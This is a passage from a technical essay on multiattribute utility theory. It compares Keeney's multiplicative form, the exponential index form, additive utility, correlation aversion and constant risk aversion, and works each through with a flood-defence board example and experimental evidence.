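The result extends to any number of objectives. Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, gives sufficient conditions that are as many as the objectives. His 1975 survey states them for three or more objectives. The analyst picks one objective, say cost. Trade-offs between cost and each other objective must not depend on the levels of the rest, and cost must be utility independent of all the others. With ten objectives this makes nine conditions on trade-offs and one on gambles. The utility function must then be either a plain sum or the multiplicative form,

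1 + K·U = (1 + K·k₁·u₁) × … × (1 + K·kₙ·uₙ).

Here uᵢ is the utility function for objective i alone, scaled from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is its scaling constant, the utility of having objective i at its best and everything else at its worst. At the ideal result every uᵢ and U equal 1, so K must satisfy

1 + K = (1 + K·k₁) × … × (1 + K·kₙ).

If the scaling constants sum to more than one, K lies between −1 and 0. If they sum to less than one, K is positive. If they sum to one, K is zero and utility is the plain sum, which the next section covers.

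The board never has to think about more than two objectives at once, or about a gamble in which more than one objective varies. To test a trade-off, the analyst finds a pair of equally good results, changes the level of a third objective in both, and asks whether they are still equally good. To test utility independence, the analyst repeats a gamble question with the other objectives set high and then low, as with the coin toss on homes. One clear mismatch refutes a condition, but a few matching answers cannot prove that it holds at every level. Keeney suggests that the forms may still be good approximations when the conditions fail slightly, or that an analyst could fit different forms to different regions.

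For his doctoral work, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Her two objectives were to avoid running short and to avoid letting blood go out of date. He found that utility independence held and built a utility function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. He noted that the interviews went smoothly even though she had no scientific training. This is encouraging evidence that people can answer such questions, but it comes from one person, and Keeney himself judged the fit. His survey also describes a study by Yntema and Klem, who modelled how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landing conditions. They compared each pilot's function with his choices between forty pairs of situations and called the results satisfactory. Their formula had eight scaling constants for three objectives, which made it more flexible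 than the multiplicative form, so its success supports the multiplicative form only indirectly.

The theorem also assumes that every combination of levels is a possible outcome, as *Decomposition of Utility Functions on Subsets of Product Sets* (1996) points out. The flood board must therefore have preferences about protecting 1,000 homes at no cost, which no engineer could offer. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* derives the additive and multiplicative forms, and a more general one, from a weaker condition. It also proves that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either the form must be additive or preferences on some objective must reverse. In the multiplicative form, the reversal happens when a factor 1 + K·kᵢ·uᵢ becomes negative. Improving any other objective then lowers overall utility. This cannot happen if scores stay between 0 and 1.

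### The two forms are one family

The multiplicative form looks quite different from the exponential of a weighted sum. But the exponential index form rearranges to

1 − (1 − exp(−γ))·U = exp(−γV).

Setting K = exp(−γ) − 1 turns the left side into 1 + K·U. Since V is a sum, the right side is a product with one factor, exp(−γwᵢzᵢ), for each objective. Each factor equals 1 + K·kᵢ·uᵢ if

kᵢ = (1 − exp(−γwᵢ)) / (1 − exp(−γ)),

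uᵢ = (1 − exp(−γwᵢzᵢ)) / (1 − exp(−γwᵢ)).

So every exponential index form is a multiplicative form. To go the other way, an analyst with K and the scaling constants computes

γ = −ln(1 + K),

wᵢ = ln(1 + K·kᵢ) / ln(1 + K),

zᵢ = ln(1 + K·kᵢ·uᵢ) / ln(1 + K·kᵢ).

The scores from the last formula run from 0 to 1 and are usually curved. If curved scores are allowed, the two forms represent exactly the same preferences.

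The weights sum to one automatically, because the product of the terms 1 + K·kᵢ is 1 + K, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The scaling constants have no such property. For two objectives with weights of 0.5, the conversion gives:

| γ | Each scaling constant | Their sum | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.269 | 0.538 | 6.389 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 1.462 | −0.865 |
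| 5.21 | 0.931 | 1.862 | −0.995 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 1.987 | −1.000 |

The sum of the scaling constants therefore reflects the board's attitude to risk, but it is an imprecise measure when the board is cautious. A scaling constant of 0.90 implies γ = 4.4 and one of 0.95 implies γ = 5.9. The board should switch to the safe flood scheme at γ = 5.21, which lies between these values, and few people can confidently tell a 90% chance from a 95% chance. A question about certainty equivalents, as in the previous section, suits such a board better.

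The formulas are easy to check for three objectives with scaling constants of 0.5 each. The equation for K reduces to K² + 6K + 4 = 0, whose root above −1 is −0.764. This gives γ = 1.44 and a weight of one third for each objective.

Scaling constants divided by their sum are easily mistaken for the weights. With γ = 2 and weights of 0.8 on homes and 0.2 on cost, the scaling constants are 0.923 and 0.381, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.71 and 0.29. If scores are linear, a home is worth $0.40m under the true weights but $0.24m under the false ones.

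Harvey (1986), in *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning*, proves a general version of the equivalence, in which the objectives are the outcomes of successive years. He assumes expected utility and trade-offs that allow an additive index of value. Three statements are then equivalent: one year is utility independent of another, utility is a linear or exponential function of the additive index, and utility is a sum or a product of functions for the separate years. He credits closely related results to Pollak, Meyer, Pratt and Keeney.

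The equivalence also gives another way to choose the index for the exponential, because V is a sum of one score per objective and V² is not. Additive scores are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so the trade-offs alone determine V up to that choice. Utility independence then implies that utility is an exponential or linear function of V. Unlike Dyer and Sarin's argument, this one does not require the board to compare the strengths of two preferences.

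Harvey turns this into a test for a board. Suppose the board accepts 180 homes in place of a coin toss between none and 400. The analyst then looks for improvements from each of these three levels that the board would give up the same amount of money for. If all homes are worth the same, each improvement might be 500 homes, which gives levels of 500, 680 and 900. The form requires the board to accept 680 homes in place of a coin toss between 500 and 900.

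### What linear scores add

Keeney's conditions leave the curve for each objective free. Suppose an analyst finds that every curve is exponential, with its own coefficient aᵢ in the objective's own units. For ten objectives, this means ten coefficients and ten scaling constants. The exponential index form with linear scores has γ and nine free weights, half as many numbers. The saving comes from the rule aᵢ = γwᵢ/Rᵢ, which the previous section derived from linear scores. In terms of the scaling constants it becomes

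aᵢ·Rᵢ = −ln(1 + K·kᵢ).

Utility independence gives no reason for this tie.

Suppose the flood board, with scaling constants of 0.731, asks for a sure 450 homes in place of the coin toss between 1,000 and none, rather than the 380 that the tie implies. Its coefficient is then 0.0004 per home instead of 0.001. The multiplicative form can represent all these answers only if the score for homes is curved, so that 500 homes score 0.43 instead of 0.5. If the score for cost remains linear, the board should pay $43m for the first 500 homes and $57m for the next 500. The risky scheme's lead over the safe one grows from 0.07 of the index to 0.10.

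A board that regards every home as equally valuable would reject those prices. Its answers about gambles would then be inconsistent with its answers about sure trade-offs, and the mathematics does not determine which to revise. Abbas and Howard would keep the trade-offs and correct the attitude to risk. An analyst who trusts the gambles would keep the curved score and ask the board to reconsider the price of a home. Either rule can go wrong, since the board may have been careless in either set of answers. The analyst should therefore put the conflict to the board before doing any more arithmetic.

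### The invariance theorem

A single condition on gambles can produce the whole formula, including the linear scores. The first section showed that a levy on both schemes leaves the formula's choice unchanged. Conversely, if adding a sure bundle to every option, such as $10m saved and 50 more homes protected, would never change the board's choice, whatever the bundle's size or the options, then the board's utility must be either a weighted sum of the levels or an exponential of a weighted sum. Chudziak and Wójcik, in *Periodic Solutions in Multivariate Invariance Arguments*, state a more general version of this theorem, which they credit to Abbas. The case of one objective goes back to Johann Pfanzagl in 1959, and Rothblum covered the case of several in *Multivariate constant risk posture* (1975).

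The theorem needs only continuous utility, but the argument is shorter if utility is also smooth. Let x be the list of levels and d the bundle. Since U(x + d) and U(x) must express the same preferences over gambles,

U(x + d) = λ(d)·U(x) + μ(d), with λ(d) positive.

Differentiating with respect to the level of objective i removes μ:

Uᵢ(x + d) = λ(d)·Uᵢ(x),

where Uᵢ is the slope of U in that direction. Moving by d therefore multiplies all the slopes by the same number, and their ratios, which are the trade-off rates, are the same everywhere. A function with constant trade-off rates depends only on a weighted sum S = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, so U = F(S) for some curve F. Take c₁ to cₙ to be the slopes at x = 0, so that F′(0) = 1. The slope of F at the sum produced by d is then λ(d), and the equation becomes

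F′(S + T) = F′(S)·F′(T).

The only smooth solutions are F′(S) = exp(−ρS) for some constant ρ. F is linear if ρ is zero and exponential otherwise. Rescaling so that the worst result has utility 0 and the best has utility 1 gives the exponential index form with linear scores.

The condition implies both constant trade-off rates and constant risk aversion, so it is strong and easy to reject. A board that would pay less for a home once 900 were safe violates it, even if the board is indifferent to risk. The general theorem covers such a board by adding the bundle to curved scores instead of raw levels. *Invariant multiattribute utility functions* (2010) examines the condition by changing every outcome of a gamble in the same way and checking whether the certainty equivalent changes in that way too.

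The condition must hold for additions of every size. Chudziak and Wójcik show that if the analyst tries only one fixed amount of some objectives, the utility function can contain an arbitrary wave that repeats at that interval. For example, if a grant of exactly $10m left the board's choices unchanged, its utility could still rise and fall around the exponential every $10m. Such preferences are unrealistic, but the analyst has to vary the amounts to rule them out. Abbas, Aczél and Chudziak (2009), in *Invariance of Multiattribute Utility Functions under Shift Transformations*, consider bundles that add to only some objectives, or add the same amount to each. Testing only equal additions leaves many forms possible. With two objectives, exp(−gx)·f(y − x) passes the test for any function f, because adding the same amount to x and y does not change their difference.

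An analyst might also require that preferences stay the same when an independent gamble, rather than a sure bundle, is added to every option. For a single objective, *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) proves that under expected utility this condition is equivalent to the one with sure amounts, and that either implies constant risk aversion. The same holds for several objectives, because a sure bundle is a special case of an independent gamble, and with an exponential utility the extra gamble only multiplies every expected utility by the same positive number.

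Without expected utility, the conclusion is weaker. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, assumes that choices depend only on the probabilities of the results, that a better distribution never ranks lower, and that adding an independent gamble to both options never changes a choice. Every certainty equivalent that meets these conditions is an average of exponential certainty equivalents, each with its own weights and its own risk coefficient. Choices between sure results reveal only the average of the weights.

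Whitmeyer's main example also applies to the flood board. Suppose the board chooses between a sure result of 500 homes for $50m and a coin toss between no homes for nothing and 1,000 homes for $100m. All three results have an index of 0.5, so the exponential index form gives both options the same value at any γ. Another rule averages two certainty equivalents, each with a coefficient of 2, one with all the weight on cost and the other with all the weight on homes. This average ranks sure results exactly as the index does, but it gives the coin toss a value of 0.283 and the sure result a value of 0.5. The conditions permit both rules. Only the further assumption of expected utility reduces the average to one set of weights and one γ, so anyone who doubts that assumption has less reason to accept the formula.

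### A constant matrix of risk aversion

Another way to extend Pratt's result is to define risk aversion for several objectives at once and require it to be constant. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, do this for two quantities. The difficulty is that a risk premium is now a pair of amounts. A board could pay to avoid a gamble in money, in homes or in any mixture, and the gamble alone does not pick out one of these payments. Hong and colleagues therefore choose a direction in advance, (1, 1), so that the person gives up the same amount of both quantities. Their measure of risk aversion is

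A = −H / (u₁ + u₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the slopes of utility and H is the two-by-two matrix of its second derivatives. For a small gamble, the premium is half the sum of A₁₁ times the variance of the first quantity, A₂₂ times the variance of the second and 2A₁₂ times their covariance.

They then suppose that A is the same everywhere and has the form bbᵀ/(b₁ + b₂), the matrix with entries bᵢbⱼ/(b₁ + b₂). Under these assumptions the sum of the slopes, s = u₁ + u₂, must satisfy ∂s/∂mᵢ = −bᵢs, so s is a multiple of exp(−b₁m₁ − b₂m₂). Putting this back into H and integrating twice gives

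u = A₀·exp(−b₁m₁ − b₂m₂) + η·(m₁ − m₂) + D,

where A₀, η and D are constants. The special form of the matrix is hardly an extra assumption. The order of differentiation cannot affect the third derivatives of u, and for two quantities this forces the form on any constant matrix, apart from a degenerate case in which b₁ + b₂ would be zero.

The linear term distinguishes this result from the invariance theorem. The term remains because adding η to one slope and subtracting it from the other leaves their sum unchanged, so it has no effect on a measure based on the sum. It does affect choices. If the flood board's utility is −exp(−z₁ − z₂) + 0.1·(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ is the score for cost and z₂ the score for homes, the board prefers protecting 800 homes for $100m to protecting none for $50m. If both options save a further $20m and protect 200 more homes, it prefers protecting 200 homes for $30m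 to protecting 1,000 for $80m. Adding the same sure bundle to both options has reversed a riskless choice, even though the matrix is constant. Requiring A to be constant along a second direction as well would force η to be zero and restore the exponential of a weighted sum.

Hong and colleagues apply the formula to probabilities rather than amounts. Participants in their experiment chose which of two customers to target with a promotion, and m₁ and m₂ were the customers' chances of buying. The paper defines u as an expected utility over the possible purchases. Such a utility is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so it cannot contain the exponential term. The formula makes sense only as a direct description of how people value pairs of probabilities, not as an expected utility.

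Constant risk aversion poorly described how people judged probabilities in the experiment, which recruited 2,640 people and covered 1,873 problems. For participants who saw only the customers' probabilities, the constant model was 67% accurate on held-out problems, the same as a risk-neutral model. A model in which risk aversion falls as the probabilities rise reached 75%, and prospect theory, applied to the distribution of total purchases, reached 89%. The experiment did not test constant risk aversion for gambles on money or homes.

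## The view that utilities should be added objective by objective

Many analysts use the simplest member of the family that Keeney derived, the plain sum that results when the scaling constants add up to one:

U = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ).

The formula resembles the index V, but each curve uᵢ already includes the attitude to risk. The analyst averages the total over the possible outcomes and does not apply an exponential afterwards.

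Adding utilities objective by objective lets the flood board have a different attitude to risk for each objective. It could be neutral about homes and cautious about money, which linear scores and a single γ do not allow. The analyst can ask about gambles on one objective at a time, and only the few questions that set the scaling constants require anyone to judge a combination of results. Forecasters also have fewer probabilities to estimate. With ten objectives at three possible levels each, an additive utility needs 20 probabilities, while the full joint distribution needs 59,048. Analysts have added scores in large public decisions, as they did for US nuclear waste sites in 1986.

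Adding utilities saves the most work when there are many options. *Nonadditive Multiattribute Utility Functions for Portfolio Decision Analysis* (Liesiö and Vilkkumaa, 2021) explains why analysts who choose portfolios of projects usually add up the projects' utilities. They need only one utility function, for a single project, and standard optimization software then finds the best portfolio within the budget. In a healthcare example, the programmes' expected utilities, which allow for the chance of failure, are 0.34 for early detection, 0.18 for psychological therapies and 0.16 for workforce development. Adding them makes the last two together exactly as good as early detection, although spreading the effort over two programmes would usually reduce the chance of achieving nothing. Liesiö and Vilkkumaa object that an additive portfolio value has no parameter for adjusting this attitude to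 risk.

### The condition behind the sum

Peter Fishburn published conditions for additive utility in 1965. The main one, which decision analysts call additive independence, is that the decision maker cares only about the probabilities of results on each objective separately, not about how results on different objectives are combined.

The proof for two objectives takes a few lines. Let u(x₀, y₀) = 0 at a base point, and compare two coin tosses. One yields (x, y) or (x₀, y₀), and the other yields (x, y₀) or (x₀, y). Both give an even chance of x or x₀ and an even chance of y or y₀, so the condition requires indifference:

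½·u(x, y) + ½·0 = ½·u(x, y₀) + ½·u(x₀, y).

Doubling both sides gives u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y), a sum of one function for each objective. Conversely, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected value of an additive utility depends only on the separate probabilities for each objective.

Additive independence is stronger than utility independence, which allows an extra term proportional to the product of the two utility functions. Additive independence can be quick to test. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) mentions a 1997 method by Delquié and Luo that needs only two indifference judgements.

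### Two gambles for the flood board

Suppose the flood board is comparing two gambles, each decided by a coin toss. The all-or-nothing gamble gives it either 1,000 protected homes at no cost or no protected homes at a cost of $100m. The split gamble gives it either 1,000 protected homes at a cost of $100m or no protected homes at no cost. Both gambles offer an even chance of protecting 1,000 homes and an even chance of spending $100m.

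Under additive utility, the all-or-nothing gamble has expected utility ½(k₁ + k₂) = 0.5, and the split gamble has the same, ½k₁ + ½k₂ = 0.5. The shape of the utility curves makes no difference because every outcome is at one end of each scale.

The exponential index form gives the two gambles different values. With equal weights, the split gamble is worth 0.5 at any γ, and the all-or-nothing gamble is worth about 0.283 at γ = 2, as found earlier. The difference of 0.217 is worth about $43m to the board.

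Such a difference can change the choice between the schemes. So far the risky scheme has cost $40m for certain. Suppose instead that it costs $30m with probability 0.6 and $55m with probability 0.4, which still averages $40m. If the overrun happens exactly when the defence fails, the certainty equivalent at γ = 2 is 0.539. If cost and performance are independent, it is 0.566. The board should switch to the safe scheme at a γ of about 3.0 if overruns and failures coincide, but only at about 4.7 if they are independent. An additive utility gives the risky scheme the same value in both cases, so an engineer's knowledge that bad ground conditions cause both problems would not affect the result.

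### Correlation aversion

Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined a kind of risk aversion that can exist only when there is more than one objective. For two objectives with worse levels x and y and better levels X and Y, a person has this aversion if they prefer an even chance of (x, Y) or (X, y) to an even chance of (x, y) or (X, Y). Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny named it correlation aversion in 1980.

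For a smooth utility function the test is the sign of one derivative, because

u(X, Y) + u(x, y) − u(x, Y) − u(X, y)

is the integral of ∂²u/∂x∂y over the rectangle between the two pairs of levels. If this derivative is negative everywhere, an improvement in one objective adds less when the other is already good, and the person is correlation averse. It is zero everywhere for an additive utility. For the exponential index form it is

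∂²U/∂z₁∂z₂ = −γ·w₁·w₂·U′(V),

which is negative exactly when γ is positive. The same number therefore controls two attitudes. A board with linear scores that is cautious about homes must also dislike bad results arriving together, by an amount it has no freedom to choose. Among the three forms that Richard considered, only the multiplicative form with a negative K has the property. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* extends his results to utility functions that need not be smooth.

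Harvey describes the motive as an aversion to "catastrophe", and his test uses one gamble instead of two. The board finds two different results that it considers equally good, such as 1,000 homes for $100m and no homes at no cost. It then says whether it prefers one of these for certain or the all-or-nothing gamble. If the board is indifferent in every such comparison, its utility must equal its additive index of value.

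Tsetlin and Winkler extended the idea from single results to gambles. In *Multiattribute utility satisfying a preference for combining good with bad* (2009), they show that anyone who wants more of every objective and prefers to combine good gambles with bad ones should have a utility that is a weighted average of multiattribute exponentials. The exponential index form with positive γ is the special case with a single exponential.

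A rational person need not be correlation averse. Suppose a patient's utility is quality of life multiplied by the square root of years. Extra years are worth more in good health, so the patient would rather gamble on a long healthy life or a short unhealthy one than on a long unhealthy life or a short healthy one. Additive utility cannot represent this preference, but the exponential index form can, with a negative γ, because a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms.

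### What people choose

There is fairly good evidence that people on average dislike correlated risks, but the evidence for individuals is mixed. In 1980 Detlof von Winterfeldt offered 18 people gambles over petrol and ground beef. One coin toss gave either 16 gallons of petrol and ten pounds of beef or nothing, and another gave either the petrol or the beef. All but two people showed an aversion to correlated risks. Andersen and colleagues, who describe this experiment, also cite two studies of hypothetical choices from the 1980s, one supporting neutrality towards correlation and the other rejecting it.

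Their own experiment involved 413 Danes, drawn to represent the adult population, and the two objectives were payments at two dates. Participants chose between a lottery that paid a large amount at one date and a small amount at the other, and a lottery that paid either large amounts at both dates or small amounts at both. Other tasks measured each person's caution about immediate payments and their impatience, because both also affect these choices. The estimates showed correlation aversion, and forcing the utility to be additive made the fit significantly worse. For an even chance of 3,850 kroner at both dates or 100 kroner at both, the estimated risk premium was 1,522 kroner, of which correlation aversion accounted for 612. The estimates depend on the utility formulas the researchers assumed.

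Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, avoided such formulas. They asked 256 students in Rotterdam what immediate sum was as good as two payments some weeks apart, each €5 or €10 on a coin toss. The two tosses could match, be independent or always give opposite results. On average the students valued opposite results above matching ones, by 6–8% of the value of the independent pair. However, Rohde and Yu classified more students as neutral than averse, by 90 to 63 towards matching results and 95 to 74 towards opposite results. Some of this neutrality may come from the method, since the list of immediate sums had only 20 rows from €1 to €20, and a preference worth less than a euro would often not show.

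The same data are hard to reconcile with any form of expected utility. The independent pair is an even mixture of the matching and the opposite pairs, so under expected utility its value must lie between theirs. A person who prefers independent results to matching ones must also prefer opposite results to independent ones. Only 32–42% of the students had the same attitude in both comparisons. Random error explains part of the mismatch, since a student who accidentally overvalues the independent pair will look more averse in one comparison and less averse in the other.

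The small amounts are also a reason for caution in applying the result elsewhere. For someone with exponential utility over the total, a 6–8% difference on these stakes implies a risk tolerance of perhaps €10 to €20, which is too low for anyone to manage their savings with. The students probably judged the payments separately from the rest of their money, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the preference than of its strength.

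People can be correlation averse in some cases and correlation seeking in others. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2018), in *Measuring multivariate risk preferences in the health domain*, found correlation aversion for gains in longevity and wealth but correlation seeking for losses. An exponential with a constant positive γ cannot describe both. Ebert and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences*, paired wealth with waiting time and with another person's wealth. According to Rohde and Yu, participants in the published version chose the correlation-averse option an average of 1.92 times out of three, compared with 1.5 for guessing. Gangadharan, Harrison and Leroux (2019), in *Are risks over multiple attributes traded off?*, studied donations to risky aid projects. Donors were generally averse to risk across several outcomes and treated the outcomes as substitutes.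 Aid experts tend to regard them as complements, which would be a reason to prefer good results that occur together.

### Replies for the additive side

A defender of additive utility can object that payments at two dates are hardly separate objectives. Someone who can save and borrow cares mainly about the total, and the all-or-nothing lottery makes that total riskier. Andersen and colleagues assume that their participants could not use financial markets to undo the lotteries. To the extent that participants could, the experiment measured ordinary risk aversion about money and is weak evidence about homes and cost.

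The objectives may also matter to different people. Suppose taxpayers across the country pay for the defence, while only the residents of one valley can be flooded. Under both the all-or-nothing and the split gamble, each taxpayer has a 50% chance of a bill and each resident has a 50% chance of protection. No individual has any reason to prefer one gamble to the other, so a board that served each person's own prospects would be indifferent. This seems to me the best argument for additive utility, but it applies only when different people bear the two losses. In a town where the same households pay the taxes and suffer the floods, the all-or-nothing gamble gives them a 50% chance of both losses.

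The large share of neutral people also supports additive utility as a description of how people choose. It is weaker support for additive utility as a standard of good choice, because much apparent indifference to correlation may be a failure to notice it. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2010), in *Correlation Neglect in Financial Decision-Making*, gave people pairs of investment problems that offered identical sets of attainable returns and differed only in how the assets were correlated. Any theory based on final outcomes predicts the same behaviour in both problems of a pair, but people behaved very differently.

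### Where to put the exponential

An analyst who likes exponentials can put them in three places. The exponential index form puts one outside the weighted sum. Additive utility can have one inside the sum for each objective:

U = Σ wᵢ·(1 − exp(−γzᵢ)) / (1 − exp(−γ)).

A further possibility is the logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentials:

G = −(1/γ)·ln Σ wᵢ·exp(−γzᵢ).

G has the same form as the certainty equivalent of a gamble, with weights in place of probabilities. As γ grows, the term for the lowest score dominates the sum, so G moves towards that score. When both scores are equal, G equals their common value.

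Two sure results show the difference. One scores 0.5 on both objectives, like the safe flood scheme, and the other scores (1, 0), like spending nothing and protecting nobody. With equal weights, the exponential outside the sum gives both an index of 0.5 at every γ. With the exponentials inside and γ = 2, the balanced result has a utility of 0.731 and the lopsided one 0.5. The logarithmic form G gives the balanced result 0.5 and the lopsided one 0.283. G always ranks sure results in the same order as the additive utility, because it is an increasing transformation of that utility.

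The table puts all three on a common scale, with γ = 2. Each entry is the score c for which a sure result of (c, c) is as good as the option being valued. For the logarithmic form, the analyst averages G over the outcomes.

| Place of the exponential | Sure result (1, 0) | All-or-nothing gamble | Split gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the sum | 0.500 | 0.283 | 0.500 |
| Inside the sum | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
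| Logarithm of the sum | 0.283 | 0.500 | 0.283 |

Only applying the exponential to the whole sum leaves trade-offs between certain outcomes unchanged. If it is applied to each score before adding, a home is worth $0.1m when the two scores are equal, but about $0.74m when no homes are safe and no money has been spent. Changing γ would change these prices, so the board's caution would affect its choices between schemes with no risk. The logarithmic form has the same effect on prices and also favours the all-or-nothing gamble, so it is an odd choice for a cautious board.

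A board may well want to pay more for the first homes than for the last. Harvey's framework allows for this without tying it to the board's attitude to risk. He derives exponential scores from a condition on trade-offs under certainty, and an exponential function of the sum from a condition on gambles. Each exponential has its own coefficient.

The comparison also shows that if each objective keeps its own attitude to risk, caution changes the sure trade-offs. Suppose the board's utility is additive and its sure trade-offs follow a weighted sum of linear scores. Since the sure trade-offs determine additive scores, the utility must equal the weighted sum, and the board must be neutral to risk. Any caution requires curved scores. For example, a board that is indifferent between 380 homes for certain and a coin toss between 1,000 and none has an additive utility of about 0.62 for 500 homes.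 If its utility for cost is linear and the scaling constants are equal, it must be willing to pay $62m for the first 500 homes and only $38m for the rest.

Economists have the same difficulty with consumption over time. As Andersen and colleagues explain, additive utility makes a person's risk aversion the inverse of their willingness to shift consumption between periods. The additive model can therefore explain why people shift so little only if they are implausibly risk averse.

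### Combining first or averaging first

Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, describe the disagreement in terms of the order of two operations. A person who aggregates first combines the objectives within each possible outcome and then takes the expectation:

E[u(x₁, …, xₙ)].

A person who takes expectations first works out an expected utility for each objective and then combines them:

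v(E[u₁(x₁)], …, E[uₙ(xₙ)]).

Aggregating the objectives before taking expectations is ordinary expected utility, and it can respond to correlation between objectives. Taking each objective's expectation first always ignores correlation, and it is not expected utility unless v is essentially a sum. Additive utility fits both descriptions because the order doesn't affect a sum. Ke and Zhang also allow a person to evaluate one objective conditional on the result of another, and their general model arranges objectives in a tree that mixes all three methods.

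The exponential index form aggregates first, but when the objectives are independent, Keeney's shortcut of replacing each one by its certainty equivalent gives the same answer. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. Hence

CE = −(1/γ)·ln E[exp(−γ Σ wᵢzᵢ)]

= −(1/γ)·ln Π E[exp(−γwᵢzᵢ)]

= Σ wᵢ·CEᵢ,

where CEᵢ = −(1/(γwᵢ))·ln E[exp(−γwᵢzᵢ)].

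Here Π means the product over the objectives, and CEᵢ is the certainty equivalent for objective i alone, calculated with a coefficient of γwᵢ on its score. If the board faces independent coin tosses between the best and worst levels of each objective, each toss has a certainty equivalent of 0.380 at γ = 2, and so does the index. The all-or-nothing and split gambles have these same probabilities for each objective considered separately, so taking expectations first would give both a value of 0.380. Aggregating the scores first gives 0.283 for the all-or-nothing gamble and 0.5 for the split gamble.

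### Separate evaluation and dominance

Adding certainty equivalents instead of utilities can lead people to choose options that are plainly worse, although it seems to let the additive side keep linear trade-offs and still be cautious. Ke and Zhang discuss a pair of choices that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied in 1981 and Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker took up in 2009. Participants choose between a sure gain of $2.40 and a 25% chance of $10, and between a sure loss of $7.50 and a 75% chance of losing $10. At least 28% take the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $2.40 and a 75% chance of losing $7.60. The opposite pair gives the same chances of gaining $2.50 or losing $7.50, so it is better by ten cents in either case. People who look at each choice separately, without working out the totals, are cautious about the gain and take a risk on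 the loss.

Ke and Zhang analyse people who sort sources of income into groups, find a certainty equivalent for each group's total and add them up. They prove that, among such people, only those whose preferences amount to expected utility over total income always respect dominance, meaning that they never choose a plainly worse distribution of total income. Suppose two bets depend on the same coin toss, one paying $10 on heads and the other $10 on tails. Someone with a risk tolerance of $10 who evaluates the bets separately values each at $3.80, or $7.60 in total, and so would rather have a sure $8 than both bets, even though together they pay $10 for certain.

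If the sources are independent, separate evaluation can also respect dominance, but only if every group has the same utility function and that function has constant absolute risk aversion. The exponential works because, as the calculation above shows, the separate certainty equivalents add up to the certainty equivalent of the total. Under the same conditions, the person does not care whether a given distribution of total income comes from one source or from several independent ones. Ke and Zhang show that, for gains alone, people whose risk aversion falls as the amount rises prefer a single source, and that finer groups strengthen the preference.

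Separate evaluation still has a problem when utilities are added instead of certainty equivalents. Ke and Zhang point out that, with a concave utility for each source, a sure dollar from each of two sources ranks above a sure two dollars from one of them, although the total is the same.

The requirement of a common function applies to the flood board as long as it values every home at $0.1m. The index form's coefficients of 0.01 per million dollars and 0.001 per home are then equal per dollar of value. Suppose the board kept 0.01 for money but used 0.0004 for homes. A coin toss between saving $100m and saving nothing would be worth $38m to it. A coin toss between protecting 950 homes and none would be worth 430 homes, or $43m, so the board would choose the gamble on homes. But at $0.1m per home, that gamble yields $95m or nothing, while the gamble on money yields $100m or nothing with the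 same chances. To avoid such choices, the board must either accept one coefficient per dollar of value or stop valuing every home at the same amount.

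## The view that risk aversion should not be constant

The exponential index form needs only one number for risk because it assumes that the board is equally cautious whatever its circumstances. Critics doubt this. A family with $2m in savings has much less reason than a family with $20,000 to refuse an even chance of gaining $15,000 or losing $10,000. The same seems to hold for companies. The rule of thumb mentioned earlier puts a firm's risk tolerance at about a sixth of its equity, so a firm whose equity doubles should accept about twice the risk. Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, traces corporate caution to the costs of financial distress, such as conflicts between shareholders and bondholders. A given loss is less likely to push a firm with larger reserves into distress, so that firm has less reason to be cautious.

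Doing well on one objective may also change which risks are worth taking on another, as with the flood board that wanted something to show for the money it had already committed. Harvey thinks constant risk aversion is often less realistic when good results in some years make people more willing to take risks in others.

With linear scores, the exponential index form rules out both patterns, because the coefficient in natural units, γwᵢ/Rᵢ, does not depend on the level of objective i or of any other objective. With γ = 2, the premium for avoiding a coin toss between protecting 100 more homes and 100 fewer is about five homes, whether the board expects to protect 200 homes or 800, and whether the scheme costs $10m or $90m.

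Curved scores remove only part of the restriction. Since V is a sum of separate scores, both terms of the chain rule for objective i depend only on xᵢ, so the board's attitude to gambles on homes can change with the number of homes but not with the cost. Dyer and Sarin's explanation of why the rich take larger gambles therefore does not cover a board that takes more risks with homes because it has saved money.

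### Rabin's calibration

The economist Matthew Rabin raised a different problem, about the size of the coefficient. Suppose a person with exponential utility for money turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. With a coefficient of a per dollar, refusing makes sense only if

½·exp(100a) + ½·exp(−110a) ≥ 1,

which requires a to be at least about 0.0009. Now offer the same person an even chance of losing L dollars or gaining G. However large G is, the term exp(−aG) cannot fall below zero, so the person refuses every such bet if ½·exp(aL) ≥ 1, or

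L ≥ ln 2/a ≈ $760.

Someone who refuses the small bet would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $760 or gaining a billion.

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, cites a similar example by Hansson. In it, a person with constant risk aversion is indifferent between a sure $7 and a coin toss for $21. If y = exp(−7a), then y = ½ + ½y³, so y ≈ 0.618. This person therefore prefers a sure $7 to any gamble with less than a 38% chance of winning, whatever the prize.

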